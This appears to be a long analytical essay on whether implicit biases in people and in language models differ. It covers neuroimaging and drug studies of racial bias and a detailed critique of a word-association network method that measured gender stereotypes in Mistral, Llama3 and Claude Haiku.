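*A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* (Chekroud, Everett and colleagues, 2014) found the wider literature less consistent. In one experiment with seven participants, the left amygdala responded more to black faces than to white ones when people judged whether someone was over 21, but the right amygdala responded less to black faces when they judged whether the person would like a particular vegetable. In another study, African American participants also responded more strongly to African American faces.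 When researchers divided faces into two invented teams, each with equal numbers of black and white members, the amygdala responded more to participants' own team. A simple dislike of outsiders would not predict this pattern of results.

Chekroud and colleagues argue that the amygdala is responding to possible threat, because people in the United States and elsewhere have learned to associate black men with danger. That would explain why some African American participants show the response too. It would also make the emotion depend on a stereotype, the belief that black men are dangerous. But the amygdala is also involved in positive emotion and memory for faces, and it may react to uncertainty, so its activity is not a direct measure of fear.

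### A patient without a working amygdala

Brain scans can show that a region is active during a task, but not whether the task depends on it. In *Intact performance on an indirect measure of race bias following amygdala damage*, Phelps, Cannistraci and Cunningham (2003) therefore tested SP, a 58-year-old white woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Surgeons had removed the right amygdala ten years earlier to treat her epilepsy, and the left was already diseased. Two white women in their sixties without amygdala damage took the same tests.

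All three expressed favourable attitudes towards black Americans in a questionnaire but showed the usual bias on the IAT. SP took 693 milliseconds longer on average when black faces shared a key with good words than when they shared one with bad words, and the other two women took 273 milliseconds longer. But SP was slow at everything, and the effects were similar in size after allowing for each person's speed and variability.

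A person can therefore show an IAT bias without a normal amygdala. This counts somewhat against the theory of Amodio and Devine, which links implicit evaluation to the amygdala and circuits below the cortex, and fits better with the idea that much of an IAT score reflects semantic valence. SP may have known which faces and words went together in her culture without having the emotional response that usually accompanies this knowledge.

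One patient can't settle the matter. Phelps and colleagues mention that SP's amygdala may have helped her acquire the bias before her illness and surgery, and that she may no longer have needed it to express what she had learned. They also suggest that she may have compensated for the damage by doing the task differently, and that a test requiring less deliberate sorting might have revealed a deficit. None of the tests measured her bodily reactions to the faces, so it is unknown whether she had any.

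### A drug that lowers the heart rate

A drug experiment can give stronger evidence of causation, because researchers decide at random who takes the drug. Propranolol is a common heart medicine that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal. If people's feelings contribute to their IAT scores, reducing arousal with propranolol might lower those scores.

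Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2012), in *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias*, gave 18 white volunteers a 40-milligram dose and another 18 an identical capsule with no active ingredient. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. Two hours later, everyone did a racial IAT. These were the results:

| Measure | Placebo | Propranolol |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IAT effect | 1.02 | 0.26 |
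| Mean time, black faces paired with negative words | 703 ms | 789 ms |
| Mean time, black faces paired with positive words | 866 ms | 821 ms |
| Fall in pulse after two hours (beats per minute) | 1.7 | 8.6 |

The difference in the IAT effect was statistically significant (p = 0.03). About a third of the people who took propranolol sorted faster when black faces shared a key with positive words, while nobody in the placebo group did. But the drug did not change how warmly the volunteers said they felt towards black and white people, or how tense, angry or happy they said they were.

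If the bias consisted only of stored links, calming the body should not reduce it, since that does not change what a person knows. But the drug could have influenced the sorting task in some other way. Chris Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University, told the Science Media Centre that it might have altered implicit processes in general. Terbeck and colleagues point out that propranolol does not impair people on the Stroop task, in which they name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word. That makes a general loss of mental sharpness less likely. An IAT about flowers and insects would have been a better check, because if propranolol also reduced that effect, the original result would be weak evidence about race or fear.

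In a second experiment, reported in *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2015), 40 white volunteers took either propranolol or a placebo, had a brain scan and then did the IAT. The average score was again lower with the drug, 0.46 compared with 0.81, but this time the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a change only in the predicted direction.

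The scans showed no difference in the amygdala's response to black and white faces. People given propranolol showed less activity in response to black faces in the thalamus and the fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise faces. Terbeck and colleagues suggest that the drug may influence how the brain categorises faces by race. If so, it may act before any evaluation. A person who is slower to see a face as black has less opportunity to apply a feeling or a stereotype. Arousal could still play a part by making people pay more attention to race, but neither experiment isolated an emotion as the cause of the bias.

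### Feelings and discrimination

Amygdala activity and IAT scores are only indirectly related to how people treat one another. Other researchers ask people about their feelings and beliefs and test which predict discrimination. *(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them*, a paper on contact between social groups, summarises a meta-analysis of 57 studies in which feelings towards a group predicted discrimination about twice as strongly as stereotypes did. Stereotypes and other beliefs were related to discrimination that people reported in themselves, but not to discrimination that researchers observed.

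The same paper describes four studies in which admiration, envy, contempt and pity were better than stereotypes at predicting people's tendencies to help or harm members of a group. These emotions are more specific than a general positive or negative attitude. Someone who envies a group they consider competent but cold may treat its members quite differently from members of a group they pity. Averaging these emotions into a single positive or negative score would lose much of that difference.

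These findings are correlations, and people who have treated a group badly may come to dislike it to justify what they did. The measures of feeling may also reflect a good deal of knowledge, because few participants in studies of prejudice learn to separate feeling from knowledge before they answer, as one group did in the experiment by Hamzani and colleagues. Part of the apparent influence of emotion could therefore come from a settled opinion that a group is bad, which would still be an evaluative bias but not necessarily an affective one.

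Whether feelings or beliefs matter more also depends on the behavior. According to Amodio and Devine, an earlier meta-analysis of self-reported attitudes found that feelings predicted emotional and nonverbal responses to African Americans, while beliefs predicted endorsement of stereotypes and support for policies that disadvantage them. They also describe a 1995 experiment in which people who showed a stronger negative evaluation of black people on an indirect test were less friendly to a black experimenter. The same test did not predict their views on the verdict in the trial of police officers for beating Rodney King, a black motorist. Beliefs held without strong feeling may therefore do the most damage in decisions that people make on paper, without meeting members of the group.

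### Learning to like something by association

People can also acquire evaluations through mere pairing. In evaluative conditioning, a neutral item repeatedly appears alongside things that people already like or dislike, and their evaluation of it shifts in the same direction. In a typical experiment, participants watch a long series of pictures and words, supposedly to spot an unrelated target. One unfamiliar cartoon character repeatedly appears with pleasant words and images, and another with unpleasant ones. Afterwards, participants tend to rate the first character more favourably.

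These experiments bear on the argument that nothing evaluative can come from co-occurrence, because people end up preferring one of two characters who differ only in what they are paired with. Psychologists disagree about whether the pairing strengthens an association automatically or people notice it and infer that the character is good or bad. Under either explanation, a regularity in what people see has changed their evaluation. A newspaper that keeps putting the name of a minority next to reports of crime could have the same effect on its readers.

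A defender of the contrast between people and models can reply that evaluative conditioning transfers an existing preference rather than creating one. The participants liked puppies or disliked rotting food before the experiment began, and some of those reactions go back to pleasure, pain or disgust. The character acquires its value from these earlier reactions. During pretraining, a language model has only text to learn from. Its representation of a word for a group may come to resemble its representation of "disgusting", but it learned that representation from the surrounding words too, without any experience of being disgusted.

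The reply has some force as an argument about affect, but it is much weaker as an argument that a model can't acquire a disposition to judge a group as worse. Even the crude film-review program gave some reviews lower ratings without feeling disgust. People can similarly avoid a food they have never tasted because others describe it as revolting.

### What the tests can reveal about feeling

An IAT score shows only which pairings someone finds easier. Researchers can't use it to distinguish fear of a group from contempt for it, and the term "implicit attitude" could refer to either.

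Replication Index, a blog that criticises research in psychology, objects to the idea that implicit measures reveal attitudes hidden from the person who has them, and denies that there is any evidence for prejudice outside awareness. When people appear less prejudiced on a questionnaire than on an IAT, the more ordinary explanation is that they give the answers they think others want to hear. Chekroud and colleagues describe this explanation as widely accepted for racial prejudice. But this dispute is about awareness and honesty, and settling it would not tell us how much emotion is involved. Someone may know that they hold a low opinion of a group and feel nothing when they meet its members, or notice that they are tense without knowing why.

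To detect affect, researchers need to combine the IAT with a measure that does not depend on sorting things into good and bad, such as the startle test or recordings of heart rate and facial muscles. They could also show the same faces many times, as Itkes and colleagues did with other pictures. If the bodily response faded but the sorting bias remained, feeling would probably contribute little to the IAT score.

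Free associations reveal even less about what a person feels while responding. Someone terrified of spiders might respond to "spider" with "fear", but so might a biologist who keeps spiders as pets. The person with the phobia might also say "web".

Combining people's answers into a network makes it harder to tell what each person felt. If twenty of about a hundred people respond to the cue "spider" with "fear", the link between the two words has the same strength whether all twenty were afraid or none were. It helps to compare networks from groups that differ on a separate measure of emotion, such as students with high and low maths anxiety, because the evidence of feeling then comes from outside the network.

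Without a separate measure of that kind, it would be hard to tell why a human network contained more emotional words than a model's. People might produce more of them because they feel something about the cue, but they might also be more willing to write "hate" or "disgusting" than an assistant that developers have trained to be polite.

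## How does a word association network measure bias?

Free associations record only direct links. Few people would answer "woman" with "compassionate", but they might answer "woman" with "mother", "mother" with "caring" and "caring" with "compassionate". A network built from thousands of cues captures these indirect links. To estimate how strongly a word for a group activates words for different traits, Abramski and colleagues turn each set of answers into a network, let activation spread from the group word, and compare how much reaches each trait.

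### From answers to a network

The human answers come from the Small World of Words. *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon* (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80,000 people took part and that each saw only 14 to 18 of the cues. The network therefore represents the combined associations of many people rather than any one person's memory.

The language models' answers come from *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2025), which repeated that experiment with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same cues. The prompt asked for the first three words the model associated with the cue, and gave "water, beach, sun" as an example answer to "sea". Each model answered the prompt a hundred times for each cue, with each repetition taking the place of one participant.

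All three are small models that were in use in 2024. Developers have since released far more capable ones, but researchers still use these three. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same machine answers, and Abramski and colleagues used Mistral and Llama3 when they applied their bias measure again in April 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the gender test with newer models, so its results may not hold for current assistants.

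Before building a network from the answers, Abramski and colleagues corrected spelling, changed plurals to singulars and merged duplicate cues, which left 11,545 cues. Some of the machine answers made no sense. For example, Mistral often responded to unrelated cues with "input" and "output", which are words from the prompt.

Each link in the network joins a cue to a response, and its weight is the number of times people gave that response to that cue. If 20 people answer "dog" with "cat", the link has a weight of 20. If 25 people also answer "cat" with "dog", Abramski and colleagues keep the larger number and treat the link as running in both directions. This makes the calculations easier but discards the difference between the two directions. People may often answer "stork" with "baby" and rarely answer "baby" with "stork", yet activation can pass from "baby" to "stork" in the finished network.

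They then removed every word not in WordNet, a large database of English words, and every link with a weight of 1. Finally, they kept only the largest connected part of each network.

| Network | Distinct responses before filtering | Words in final network | Links | Average links per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 24,308 | 317,344 | 26 |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 20,339 | 199,103 | 20 |
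| Llama3 | 105,367 | 38,987 | 546,866 | 28 |
| Haiku | 15,275 | 15,596 | 64,599 | 8 |

Filtering removed almost three quarters of the links in the human network but only about a sixth of Haiku's, because people give many answers that nobody else gives. A network's size is also a poor guide to how human it is. Llama3's is the largest, but when Abramski and colleagues looked only at words that appear in both networks, 81% of Llama3's links were missing from the human one, compared with 24% of Haiku's. Haiku's network still lacks 84% of the human links.

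### How activation spreads

According to a theory that psychologists have used since the 1970s, reading a word activates it in memory, and the activation spreads to related words and makes them easier to recognise. The word that is activated first is the prime, and the word whose activation the researcher measures is the target. On a computer, the prime starts with a fixed amount of activation. At every step, each word keeps part of what it has and divides the rest among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links:

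new activation of j = r × a(j) + (1 − r) × sum over neighbours i of [a(i) × w(i, j) / s(i)].

Here a is a word's current activation, r is the share of that activation the word keeps, w(i, j) is the weight of the link between i and j, and s(i) is the total weight of all of i's links. Abramski and colleagues set r to 0.5. They give the prime as many units of activation as the network has words, and run the procedure for a number of steps equal to twice the network's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two words furthest apart.

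Consider a network of four words. "Woman" has a link of weight 3 to "gentle" and one of weight 1 to "doctor", while "man" has a single link, of weight 3, to "doctor". The prime starts with 100 units:

| Prime and step | Woman | Gentle | Doctor | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, after one step | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Woman, after two steps | 45.3 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 4.7 |
| Man, after one step | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
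| Man, after two steps | 6.25 | 0 | 50 | 43.75 |

When "woman" is the prime, it keeps 50 units at the first step and passes on the other 50. Three quarters of those go to "gentle" and one quarter, 12.5 units, goes to "doctor". At the second step, "doctor" keeps 6.25 units and receives another 6.25 from "woman", so it still has 12.5. When "man" is the prime, it passes 50 units to "doctor" at the first step. At the second step, "doctor" keeps 25 and receives another 25, so it still has 50. By this measure, "doctor" is therefore more strongly associated with "man" than with "woman", even though both have a direct link to it.

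The measure depends on stopping the procedure after few enough steps that the prime still makes a difference. No activation disappears under this rule, and if the procedure ran for long enough, each word's share would be proportional to the total weight of its links, whichever word was the prime. In the example, "doctor" would settle at about 28.6 units in both cases.

### The test for gender stereotypes

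For the gender test, Abramski and colleagues used five pairs of primes: woman and man, female and male, girl and boy, mother and father, feminine and masculine. The targets were 50 adjectives from a study of gendered language in job advertisements. Half are stereotypically female, such as "gentle", "nurturing" and "submissive", and half stereotypically male, such as "ambitious", "logical" and "forceful".

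Raw activation levels would be misleading because a word with many strong links collects a lot of activation from almost any prime. Abramski and colleagues therefore put the levels in a table, with a column for each prime and a row for each word in the network, and normalise them in two stages. They divide every number in a column by the square root of the sum of that column's squares, then do the same for each row. A target's values then reflect how its activation compares across the primes rather than how well connected it is. In the four-word example, with "woman" and "man" as the only primes, the values for "doctor" change from 12.5 and 50 to 0.267 and 0.964.

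They then subtract one value from the other for each adjective and each pair of primes:

- for a female-typed adjective, activation from the female prime − activation from the male prime;
- for a male-typed adjective, activation from the male prime − activation from the female prime.

A positive difference fits the stereotype. If "doctor" were one of the male-typed targets, its difference would be 0.697. With 25 adjectives and five pairs of primes, each list produces 125 differences. A Wilcoxon test ranks them by absolute size, then checks whether the positive ones tend to rank higher. The effect size is close to zero if positive and negative differences balance out. With 125 differences, the usual formula gives a maximum of about 0.87, reached only when all of them are positive.

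All four networks showed gender stereotypes. They were strongest overall in people and weakest in Mistral. Abramski and colleagues present these effect sizes as a chart, but a draft of the dataset paper, *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2024), contains figures for the same primes and adjectives in networks of the same size:

| Network | Female-typed adjectives | Male-typed adjectives |
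|---|---|---|
| People | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Mistral | 0.323 | 0.200 |
| Llama3 | 0.153 | 0.722 |
| Haiku | 0.669 | 0.412 |

Within the overall ranking, results varied by gender and by word. Llama3 had the weakest female stereotypes of the four, but its male stereotypes were slightly stronger than people's. Haiku's female stereotypes almost matched the human ones. All the networks strongly associated "mother" with "nurturing", but Haiku linked "courageous" much more with "female" than with "male".

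The human score is "strongest" only in the sense that the differences fit the stereotypes more consistently than in the models. It doesn't show that a typical difference was larger, because the test uses ranks, and dividing every difference in a network by ten would leave the effect size unchanged. Each adjective appears five times with closely related primes, so the 125 differences are not independent, and the significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are.

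The results also depend on the choice of primes. In every network, "masculine" was strongly associated with many of the male-typed adjectives, and "father" only weakly. But "masculine" partly means having the qualities people expect of men, so someone who answers it with "forceful" may be explaining the word rather than expressing a belief about men. Results for "man" and "woman" alone would be better evidence of a stereotype.

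The adjectives also differ in valence, which matters for the claim that model biases are only structural. Most of the female-typed adjectives are pleasant, with "nagging" as an exception, while the male-typed ones include "greedy", "hostile" and "reckless". A network that linked women with nicer words than men would also get a higher stereotype score, and the gender test alone can't separate this effect from gender stereotyping. Greenwald's advice to match attributes for valence is meant to avoid this problem. Abramski and colleagues use separate measures of valence and emotion for religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party, but not for gender.

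### Evidence from human priming

Activation in a network is a number produced by a formula, but we can treat it as a measure of association because it predicts how quickly people recognise words. In a lexical decision task, a participant sees a prime word and then a string of letters, and presses a key to say whether the string is a real word. People usually recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "doctrine". If spreading activation describes what happens in memory, "nurse" should also receive more activation from "doctor" than from "doctrine" in the network.

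The developers of spreadr, the software that runs the procedure, had already found this pattern in an older network of human associations. In the dataset paper, Abramski and colleagues used 50 targets to repeat the test in their four networks. Each target had a related and an unrelated prime, such as "thunder" and "hurt" for "lightning".

| Network | Effect of a related prime on activation | Correlation of activation with human reaction time |
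|---|---|---|
| People | 0.870 | −0.626 |
| Mistral | 0.859 | −0.615 |
| Llama3 | 0.869 | −0.614 |
| Haiku | 0.866 | −0.662 |

The correlations are negative because people respond faster when the target has more activation. The effects in the other column are about as large as they can be. The usual formula gives a maximum effect of 0.870 for 50 pairs, so in the human network every target must have received more activation from its related prime than from its unrelated one.

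This is good evidence that the networks distinguish related words from unrelated ones, but the test was easy. The 50 pairs in the draft are listed in order of how much the related prime sped people up, and even the last pair shows a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. They look like clear cases from a much larger collection. The correlations include both related and unrelated primes, so a measure that only sorted the pairs into those two groups would also do well. The gender test requires much finer distinctions, such as whether "woman" is slightly closer than "man" to "sympathetic", when neither is as close to it as "thunder" is to "lightning".

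*LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times* (Kinney, 2025) supports the general idea with a larger experiment and a different kind of network. Kinney used two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 to identify which of 4,988 words were related, producing 32 networks, one for each combination of model and settings. He then compared the networks with more than 420,000 reaction times from 512 people. In all 32, people tended to recognise a target more slowly when more links separated it from the prime. The networks from the smaller version of Gemini predicted reaction times better, apparently because they were denser. Those from the larger version had more isolated groups of words.

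Kinney measured the shortest path between words, not activation, and did not use free associations, so the result supports using machine-made networks to predict human priming but does not directly validate the bias measure. Both studies also compare the models' networks with *human* reaction times. They show that a model's answers contain information about which words people find related, but they do not show that anything spreads from word to word inside the model when it processes text.

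Xiao and colleagues repeated the association task with two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and counted how often each word occurred as a response to any cue. The models' counts predicted how fast people recognised and named words, but less well than human counts did. The models did better on relatedness, and scores derived from GPT-4o's associations agreed with people's similarity ratings about as well as scores derived from human associations did. Xiao and colleagues did not test for bias.

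### A hundred people and one model

The hundred answers to a cue differ among people because people have different memories and experiences. A model's answers differ mainly because of the randomness in its choice of words, which a setting called temperature controls. If a word has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

p^(1/T).

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a cue, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the more likely answer rises to 94%, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 67%. A network built from the model's answers would therefore have different edge weights at each temperature, even though the model's training hasn't changed.

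In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave 490 cues a hundred times each to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen 2.5 32B at several temperatures, and counted how many different words came first in the answers. They also scored how typical each answer was of human answers. An answer scores 1 if its popularity among people is one standard deviation above the average for all human answers to that cue.

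| Respondent | Temperature | Different first answers per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

Raising the temperature made the two smaller models' answers almost as varied as people's, but also much less typical. No setting reproduced the human combination of a few popular answers and many rare ones. Qwen's answers varied the least. For the cue "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", and the rest gave 29 other words. At a temperature of 1, Qwen answered "sand" all 100 times. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single typical person rather than a group.

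Giving a model different identities does not make its answers as varied as people's. In each prompt, Xiao and colleagues told the models to answer as a person of a particular age, gender, education and location, copied from a real participant. The models' answers still had about 2.9 bits less entropy, a measure of how varied answers are, than people's. That is roughly the difference between choosing evenly among seven words and always giving the same one.

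Low variety can change a bias score because the filter removes any link that occurs only once. Suppose a stereotypical answer has a probability of 2% and the most likely answer has 50%. At a temperature of 1, the stereotypical answer should occur about twice in a hundred repetitions, just enough for the filter to keep the link. At 0.5, its probability falls to 0.16% at most, and the filter would almost certainly remove the link. The model's network would then look less biased, or biased in a different way, even though its training and parameters were the same.

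Rodriguez and colleagues report that the creators of the machine dataset did not publish the temperature they used or provide it on request. Trials by Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that it was probably not 1. Not knowing the temperature makes it harder to compare the four networks. Abramski and colleagues interpret Haiku's sparse network as a sign of simpler conceptual knowledge, but a low temperature could also have made it sparse. The ranking of Mistral, Llama3 and Haiku by gender bias could also depend partly on temperature. Repeating the test at several temperatures would show how much the ranking changes.

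Researchers could avoid random sampling by reading the probabilities of possible answers directly from a model, if its developer allows it. Xiao and colleagues tried this, but many of the most probable outputs were fragments such as "un" and "ther", which they would have had to assemble into words before comparing them with human answers.

### From answers to internal associations

Abramski and colleagues describe their method as a way to reach a model's implicit associations without access to its internal workings. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested how much free associations reveal about those workings. They recorded the internal activity that 5,000 common nouns produced in eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then calculated how similar each pair of nouns was in that activity and in the models' answers. Two nouns count as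 similar in free association if they draw the same responses.

Averaged over models, layers and types of prompt, the correlation between internal similarity and similarity in free associations was only 0.18. In a forced-choice task, where a model had to pick the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16, the correlation was 0.43. The gap was largest for nouns for abstract things such as thoughts, attributes and feelings, and smaller for plants, animals and food. This is worrying for a method that measures links between groups and character traits, although the traits in the gender test are adjectives and Schiekiera and colleagues tested only nouns.

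Free associations may still be related to what happens inside a model, despite the low correlation. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the form of the data. When a model can answer with any word, two similar cues may draw few of the same responses, so a direct comparison misses their similarity. Spreading activation might recover some of that similarity, because it can connect two cues through a chain of other words even if they share no responses. Nobody has yet shown that it does so for internal associations.

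A score from the network method is therefore best read as a measure of how a model's answers connect group words with traits under a particular prompt and temperature. Abramski and colleagues also say it is uncertain how well such scores predict behaviour in areas such as recruitment or healthcare. A model might associate "man" with "leader" in this task but assess male and female applicants alike, or it might produce balanced associations after further training but still favour one group when ranking applicants.

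## Do the words along the paths differ between people and models?

The suggestion that language models have only structural biases comes from a study of the words that connect a gender word to a trait word in an association network. If a path runs from "feminine" through "woman" and "strong" to "forceful", then "woman" and "strong" are its intermediate nodes. For four pairs of words, Abramski and colleagues looked at whether the intermediate nodes were positive or negative in the networks of people and of Haiku. They describe the result in two incompatible ways.

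### How researchers draw the paths

Abramski and colleagues call these paths "mindset streams", a term that Brian and Stella introduced in a 2023 study of how students and experts view science subjects. A mindset stream normally consists of the shortest routes between two words. *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students* (2025) uses similar networks. It defines the length of a shortest path as the smallest number of links between two words and treats each link as one act of recall. If several routes are equally short, the drawing can include all of them and branch through many words.

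Abramski and colleagues then coloured positive words blue and negative words red. The colours depend on the cutoffs between positive, neutral and negative. In *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026), for example, a word counts as positive or negative only if its ratings differ significantly from those of all the other words, and the rest are grey.

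The drawings are meant to show the "stream of thought" from one concept to another. There is some evidence that positions in an association network reflect how people search their memories. In *Analysis of English free association network reveals mechanisms of efficient solution* (2020), Valba, Gorsky and colleagues studied puzzles in which people see several words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and look for another that goes with all of them ("cheese"). The difficulty of a puzzle depended largely on where its words lay in a network of free associations. In the easy puzzles, which more than 64% of people solved within 15 seconds, the solution depended on strong links.

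The shortest path, however, is usually the one with the fewest links, regardless of how strong they are. Suppose one route from "feminine" to "forceful" has two links that each pass on 1% of the activation they receive, and another has three links that each pass on 30%. Leaving aside the activation that each word keeps, the two-link route delivers 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the original amount, and the three-link route delivers 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, which is 270 times as much. A drawing of the shortest path would show only the two-link route, which contributes almost nothing to the bias score.

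Because the human network combines many people's answers, it may also contain paths that no single person followed from start to finish. Haim and Stella (2026), in *Cognitive Networks for Knowledge Modeling*, describe such networks as indirect proxies, which represent associations but do not implement any mental process. By this description, a mindset stream is a possible route through pooled answers rather than a record of anyone's thoughts.

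### The comparison between people and Haiku

Abramski and colleagues drew the paths from "feminine" and "masculine" to "compassionate" and "forceful". Two of these pairs fit the stereotype (feminine–compassionate and masculine–forceful), and two go against it (feminine–forceful and masculine–compassionate). They presented the drawings for people and Haiku but not for Mistral or Llama3. This is what the Results section reports:

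| Feature of the paths | People | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically shorter for the pairs that fit the stereotype | The same pattern, with even longer paths for the pairs that go against it |
| Words related to sex | Many for the pairs that go against the stereotype, none for the others | No sexual context for the pairs that go against the stereotype |
| Feminine to forceful | More negative words than positive ones | More negative words than from masculine to compassionate |
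| Masculine to compassionate | More positive words than negative ones | Fewer negative words than from feminine to forceful |

Abramski and colleagues suggest that people may view breaking the female stereotype more negatively than breaking the male one.

The lengths are mostly a point of similarity. They also add little to the gender test, because words with a strong association tend to be close together in a network. The greater length of Haiku's paths is what one would expect from a network with a fifth of the links. If links were placed at random, the typical distance between two words would be roughly

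log(number of words) / log(average links per word).

This gives about 3.1 links for a network the size of the human one and 4.6 for one the size of Haiku's. Real association networks are far from random, so their distances will differ, but the calculation shows that a sparse network can have longer paths without any difference in attitudes to women or men.

### Two accounts of the negative words

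The claim about emotion depends on the negative words. In the Results, Abramski and colleagues write of Haiku, "Similar to humans, we observe more negative concepts" between "feminine" and "forceful" than between "masculine" and "compassionate". In the Discussion, they write that more negative intermediate nodes connect pairs that go against the stereotype "in humans but not in Haiku". They call this a crucial distinction and, in the same sentence, draw their conclusion about the biases of people and language models.

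The conclusion therefore depends on a difference that the Results describe as a similarity. The words in the drawing of Haiku's paths fit the Results better, since they include "sissy", "bitchy", "pushy" and "weak". "Sissy" is an insult for a man or boy seen as effeminate, and people often use "bitchy" and "pushy" to criticise women who assert themselves. Haiku's associations between gender and character clearly pass through disparaging words, whatever the exact count on each path.

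The two passages would be consistent if the Discussion compares the pairs that go against the stereotype with the pairs that fit it, while the Results compare the two pairs that go against it with each other. Haiku could then have more negative words between "feminine" and "forceful" than between "masculine" and "compassionate", but no more than between "masculine" and "forceful". However, the Results do not report that comparison for Haiku.

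The Discussion may instead mean that the human paths contain a larger number of negative words. This would be unsurprising, since the human paths contain more words of every kind. If 30% of the words are negative in both networks, a path diagram with 40 words has 12 negative ones and a diagram with 10 words has 3. The larger number would show that the human network is richer, but not whether people are more inclined to condemn forceful women.

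The simplest explanation is that the Discussion contains a mistake. It may have come from the difference in sexual words that the Results do report between people and Haiku.

### Why the sexual words are weak evidence of feeling

Sex is a topic, and the words around it in a network can be positive or negative. Its presence on the human paths could mean that people think of forceful women and compassionate men in sexual terms, or it could be an accident of how the network stores words. Abramski and colleagues list as a limitation that a word with several meanings has only one node. "Sex" can mean the category of male or female, or it can mean an activity. A path could go from "feminine" to "sex" in the first sense and then to "rough" and "forceful" in the second, even if nobody who gave those answers connected femininity with force.

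Its absence from Haiku's paths also has several possible causes. Developers often train assistants to avoid sexual material, which may make a model less likely to give such words as associations. Haiku's answers were also much less varied than people's. In the draft of the dataset paper, Abramski and colleagues report that 41% of the words in the human network do not occur in Haiku's, so many words on the human paths could not have appeared on Haiku's. Haiku's answers are public, so it would be easy to check which sexual words are missing from them. If a word is in the answers but not on the path, the difference lies in the links between words, but if it is missing from the answers, the training or the low variety is a more likely explanation.

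### A problem with the choice of pairs

Even if the Discussion were right about the negative words, the four pairs in the drawings would be less than 1% of the 500 pairs that the ten gender words and 50 adjectives make. "Forceful" was also an unusual adjective. The draft of the dataset paper had already singled it out for the large gap between its activation by "masculine" and by "feminine", which appeared in all four networks. This makes it useful for illustrating the method, but it may not be typical of the other adjectives.

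The comparison also mixes the effect of gender with the effect of the trait, which more words alone would not fix. Abramski and colleagues contrast the paths from "feminine" to "forceful" with those from "masculine" to "compassionate", so the trait changes along with the gender word, and "compassionate" is a nicer word than "forceful". Words tend to have neighbours of similar valence. *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* (2026) notes that positive concepts may link preferentially with each other. A path that ends at "compassionate" will therefore probably pass through pleasant words such as "kind", and one that ends at "forceful" through less pleasant words such as "aggressive", wherever it starts. To find out whether people disapprove of forceful *women*, one has to compare the path from "feminine" to "forceful" with the path from "masculine"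 to "forceful".

Abramski and colleagues did not run a statistical test on the paths, so it is unknown how often differences like these would appear by chance. They drew paths for only one model, Haiku, so the conclusion about language models in general is an extrapolation. In their April 2026 follow-up, they increased the number of trait and role words to 172, which would make 1,720 pairs with the same ten gender words, but they left out Haiku and did not analyse paths or valence.

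### What a negative word on a path can show

Suppose the human path from "feminine" to "forceful" runs through "bossy", which is red. One group of participants linked "feminine" and "bossy". Another linked "bossy" and "forceful", perhaps only because the words have similar meanings. A third saw "bossy" by itself and rated it as unpleasant. None of them had to consider a forceful woman, let alone report a feeling about one.

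The red colour therefore shows semantic valence at most. It doesn't show that the participants were annoyed or afraid when they answered. It also doesn't show that they agree with the criticism, just as the moderator's knowledge of slurs doesn't imply contempt for the groups those slurs target.

The same applies to Haiku. "Bitchy" on one of its paths doesn't imply that the model has an emotional response to women or would rate a forceful woman lower in a job interview. But if the negative words on human paths are evidence of an evaluative component, so are the negative words on Haiku's paths. If such words only reflect how people talk, they are weak evidence of emotion in the human network too. Either way, the drawings don't support a sharp contrast between people and Haiku.

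The contrast is even harder to establish because people supplied the ratings for both networks, so "pushy" has the same rating in each. The method can detect whether Haiku's paths contain words that people dislike, but not whether Haiku would rate those words differently.

### A better test

Researchers could test the idea properly with all 500 pairs, of which 250 fit the stereotype and 250 go against it. For each pair, they would take the average valence of the intermediate words, leaving out the gender word and the trait themselves. They would then calculate

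D = average for pairs that go against the stereotype − average for pairs that fit it.

A negative D means pairs that go against the stereotype tend to connect through less pleasant words. Every adjective appears five times with a gender word that fits and five times with one that does not, so the general pleasantness of its neighbourhood cancels out, as does that of each gender word's neighbourhood.

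Here is a toy version with the original four pairs, using invented paths and ratings from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Each path has one word with many links and one with few:

| Pair | Word with many links | Word with few links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine–compassionate (fits) | mother, 0.9 | tender, 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Masculine–forceful (fits) | power, 0.6 | muscular, 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Feminine–forceful (goes against) | fight, 0.4 | bossy, 0.2 | 0.30 |
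| Masculine–compassionate (goes against) | father, 0.7 | sensitive, 0.7 | 0.70 |

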